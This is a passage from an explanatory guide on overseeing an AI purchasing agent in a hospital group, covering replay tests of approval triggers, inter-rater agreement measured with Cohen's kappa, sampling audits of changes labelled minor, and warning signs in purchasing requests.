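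The hospital group could do the same with harmless test orders. Staff would ask the agent to use an unlisted supplier, spend £1 more than a site's limit, and place two orders that together need confirmation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends also testing what happens when someone withdraws a permission during a long-running action.

### Replaying past changes and incidents

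Staff can test the trigger by applying it to changes the organisation has already made. They should take these from the systems' logs, because changes that nobody submitted for approval will be missing from the request forms. The people applying the trigger should not know how each change turned out. Staff should also find the change that made each past incident or near miss possible, and check whether the trigger would have sent that change to the approvers.

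Zhang and Zhang propose four measures for such a study: how often an old approval stays in force after a change, how often the agent then acts outside what that approval covered, how often a harmless change suspends the agent, and how often users have to approve again. The last two matter because a trigger that sends every change to the approvers would catch all the dangerous ones but would also suspend the agent for harmless ones.

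Suppose the hospital group replays 300 changes, and the approvers decide with hindsight that eight deserved their attention. The trigger sends them 45 changes, including seven of the eight. A simpler rule, "send every new tool", sends 30, including four of the eight. Catching three more of the changes that mattered is probably worth the 15 extra referrals. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which discusses how to schedule agents' work, recommends making this kind of comparison with a simple rule and choosing the pass mark before comparing results.

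The same work explains that a replay can mislead because past records leave out whatever people ruled out before it entered the queue, and because a new rule changes what people do next. The hospital group's log may contain no request to use an unlisted supplier, because everyone knew that finance would refuse. Once managers know about the 25% limit, some will ask for 24%. The group should therefore add invented cases to the replay and run the new trigger alongside the old procedure for a month or two before relying on it.

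Staff can also replay the agent's recorded actions to see what a proposed mandate would have allowed. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a control system that records each proposed action in a standard form, along with the policy version, the system's state and the decision. Staff can run these records through a new policy without running the agent again. The hospital group could count how many of last quarter's orders would have skipped confirmation under a £10,000 threshold. According to *DEMM-Bench* (2026), products from Styra and Permit.io already replay ordinary access decisions. They don't cover agent decisions that also depend on the model, its instructions, its tools and the rules for approval.

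A new model may propose different actions, so staff have to replay old cases through the model itself, as described earlier. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) refines this method by having staff give the new model the tool outputs that the old one received in a real case, then compare the two models' reasoning at each step as well as their final conclusions. But if February's model tries to look up a stock record that the old one never looked at, the log won't contain that record.

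### Whether two people sort changes alike

If a trigger gives different results depending on who applies it, whether a change needs several approvals is partly a matter of chance. Ethics boards for medical research show how wide the differences can be. US rules treat research on children differently if it involves no more than "minimal risk", roughly the risk of daily life or a routine examination. *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* (Levine, Genel and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey of the people who chair these boards. 81% of them considered a single blood sample minimal risk, and 48% considered an MRI scan without sedation minimal risk.

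These differences can delay research. More than a dozen boards approved a diabetes prevention trial, but another objected, partly because it considered the sugar in a screening test dangerous. The investigator pointed out that a child would drink less sugar in the test than in a medium orange drink from McDonald's. The board approved the trial six months after the first submission.

Levine and colleagues report that the experts at their conference did not want to rewrite the definition, because some ambiguity protects against rigid decisions. They recommended guides to common procedures instead. Worked examples would similarly help people apply a trigger, although a factual question such as "Can the agent choose the bank account?" should leave less to disagree about.

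To measure agreement, two people sort the same past changes without talking to each other. Suppose they sort 100. They both label 12 major and 76 minor, and they disagree about the other 12, with each calling six of those major. They agree on 88%, which sounds good. But they would agree on many changes by chance, because most changes are minor. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

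Here p_o is the share of changes on which the two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Each person labels 18% of the changes major, so p_e is 0.18² + 0.82², or about 0.70, and kappa is about 0.59. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The two people agreed on only half of the 24 changes that at least one of them labelled major, a count that is as informative as kappa and simpler.

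*Use and application of implementation science theories, models, and frameworks*, the plan for a review of health research, requires reviewers to clarify their guidance and practise again before continuing if kappa is below 0.60. Kappa is reliable only with a reasonable number of cases. In *Clinical and healthcare systems-level interventions for postpartum hemorrhage prevention and management*, some pairs of reviewers had sorted only two to ten articles, and their scores were unreliable. Two pairs had no score because they had agreed to exclude every article.

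Training can help a great deal. In *Effect of standardized training on the reliability*, novices judged whether medical trials were likely to be biased. On the question of missing results, their agreement with experienced raters (kappa) was 0.10 for those with minimal training and about 0.62 for those with standardised training. The comparison with experienced raters matters because two novices can agree and both be wrong, so the hospital group's approvers should also label the test cases.

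### Auditing the changes labelled minor

Once the trigger is in use, someone outside the purchasing team should regularly check a random sample of the changes labelled minor. If a share m of them have the wrong label, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one is

1 − (1 − m)^n.

If 5% of the changes are mislabelled, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. Auditors call this discovery sampling, and AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition* recommends it for errors that should be rare.

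| Share mislabelled | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

If the hospital group made 400 minor changes in a year and a sample of 60 contained no wrong labels, as many as 20 of the 400 could still be mislabeled. One of those might be the change that lets the agent pay a stranger, so the auditor should also check the ten or so minor changes that look most consequential.

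The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises a wrong label. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a US auditing standard, likewise separates whether errors are in the sample, which the calculation covers, from how the auditor treats them, which it doesn't. Inspectors at the San Onofre nuclear plant, for example, missed shortcomings in the operator's evaluation of its new steam generators, according to the Associated Press' *Inspector faults regulator on nuke plant review*. If the auditor recognises only 70% of wrong labels, the chance of finding one in a sample of 60 falls from 95% to 88%.

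The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has made its audits lighter since then. An older NRC inspection procedure required inspectors to review at least 18 of the changes that a plant had assessed for itself. NRC's *Comprehensive Engineering Team Inspection (CETI)* (2025) required at least seven per site every four years. NRC's *Engineering Safety Performance Inspection* (2026), in force since July, lets inspectors ask for the full list and choose from it, but sets no minimum. Inspectors have generally picked changes for their risk and complexity, which is a good way to find serious mistakes but can't show how common mistakes are.

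The NRC allows about five hours to inspect each of these assessments. At that rate, a sample of 60 would take 300 hours, which few organisations could spare. Most changes to a purchasing agent are much simpler, and at 20 minutes each, a sample of 60 would take 20 hours. The auditor, like the person who confirms each label, should work from the old and new settings rather than the request form.

### Warning signs

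Some problems show up in the pattern of requests before an audit finds them. Each of these patterns can also have an innocent cause.

| Sign | Possible problem | Possible innocent cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests or orders cluster just below a limit | Someone is avoiding review | A supplier sells a standard pallet for £4,900 | Whether the cluster existed before the limit |
| One team makes many small requests in a few weeks | It has split up a large change | A new ward is opening in stages | Whether the team planned them together |
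| Nobody proposes a major change for months | Staff label major changes minor or skip the process | The agent's work has not changed | The systems' own logs |
| Emergency permissions recur | Staff use them to avoid the approvers | A supplier keeps failing to deliver | Whether an ordinary change could have solved the problem |
| Buyers confirm orders within seconds | They have stopped reading | Most are identical weekly orders | Whether they catch planted mistakes |
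| The agent spends much more with no recorded change | Someone has changed a tool or setting unnoticed | It is the flu season | Spending in the same month last year |

There is good evidence for clustering. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a reform that let public bodies choose in advance which contractors could compete for contracts below certain values. Contracts then bunched just under the new thresholds. The effect was strongest in construction and services and weaker in goods, which are what the hospital agent buys.

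The hospital group can run a similar comparison on its own orders. Suppose that before the £5,000 rule, staff and the agent placed 66 orders a month worth £4,500 to £5,000 and 64 worth £5,000 to £5,500, and that afterwards the figures were 90 and 40. A supplier's standard pallet priced just under £5,000 wouldn't explain the shift, because it would have produced the same cluster before the rule.

Even then, everyone may have acted honestly. The NHS Counter Fraud Authority notes that staff may have good operational reasons for splitting work, and asks them to record those reasons. Ward managers might be ordering smaller quantities because a confirmation takes a day and they need gloves by the afternoon. In that case, the group should speed up confirmations before it blames anyone.
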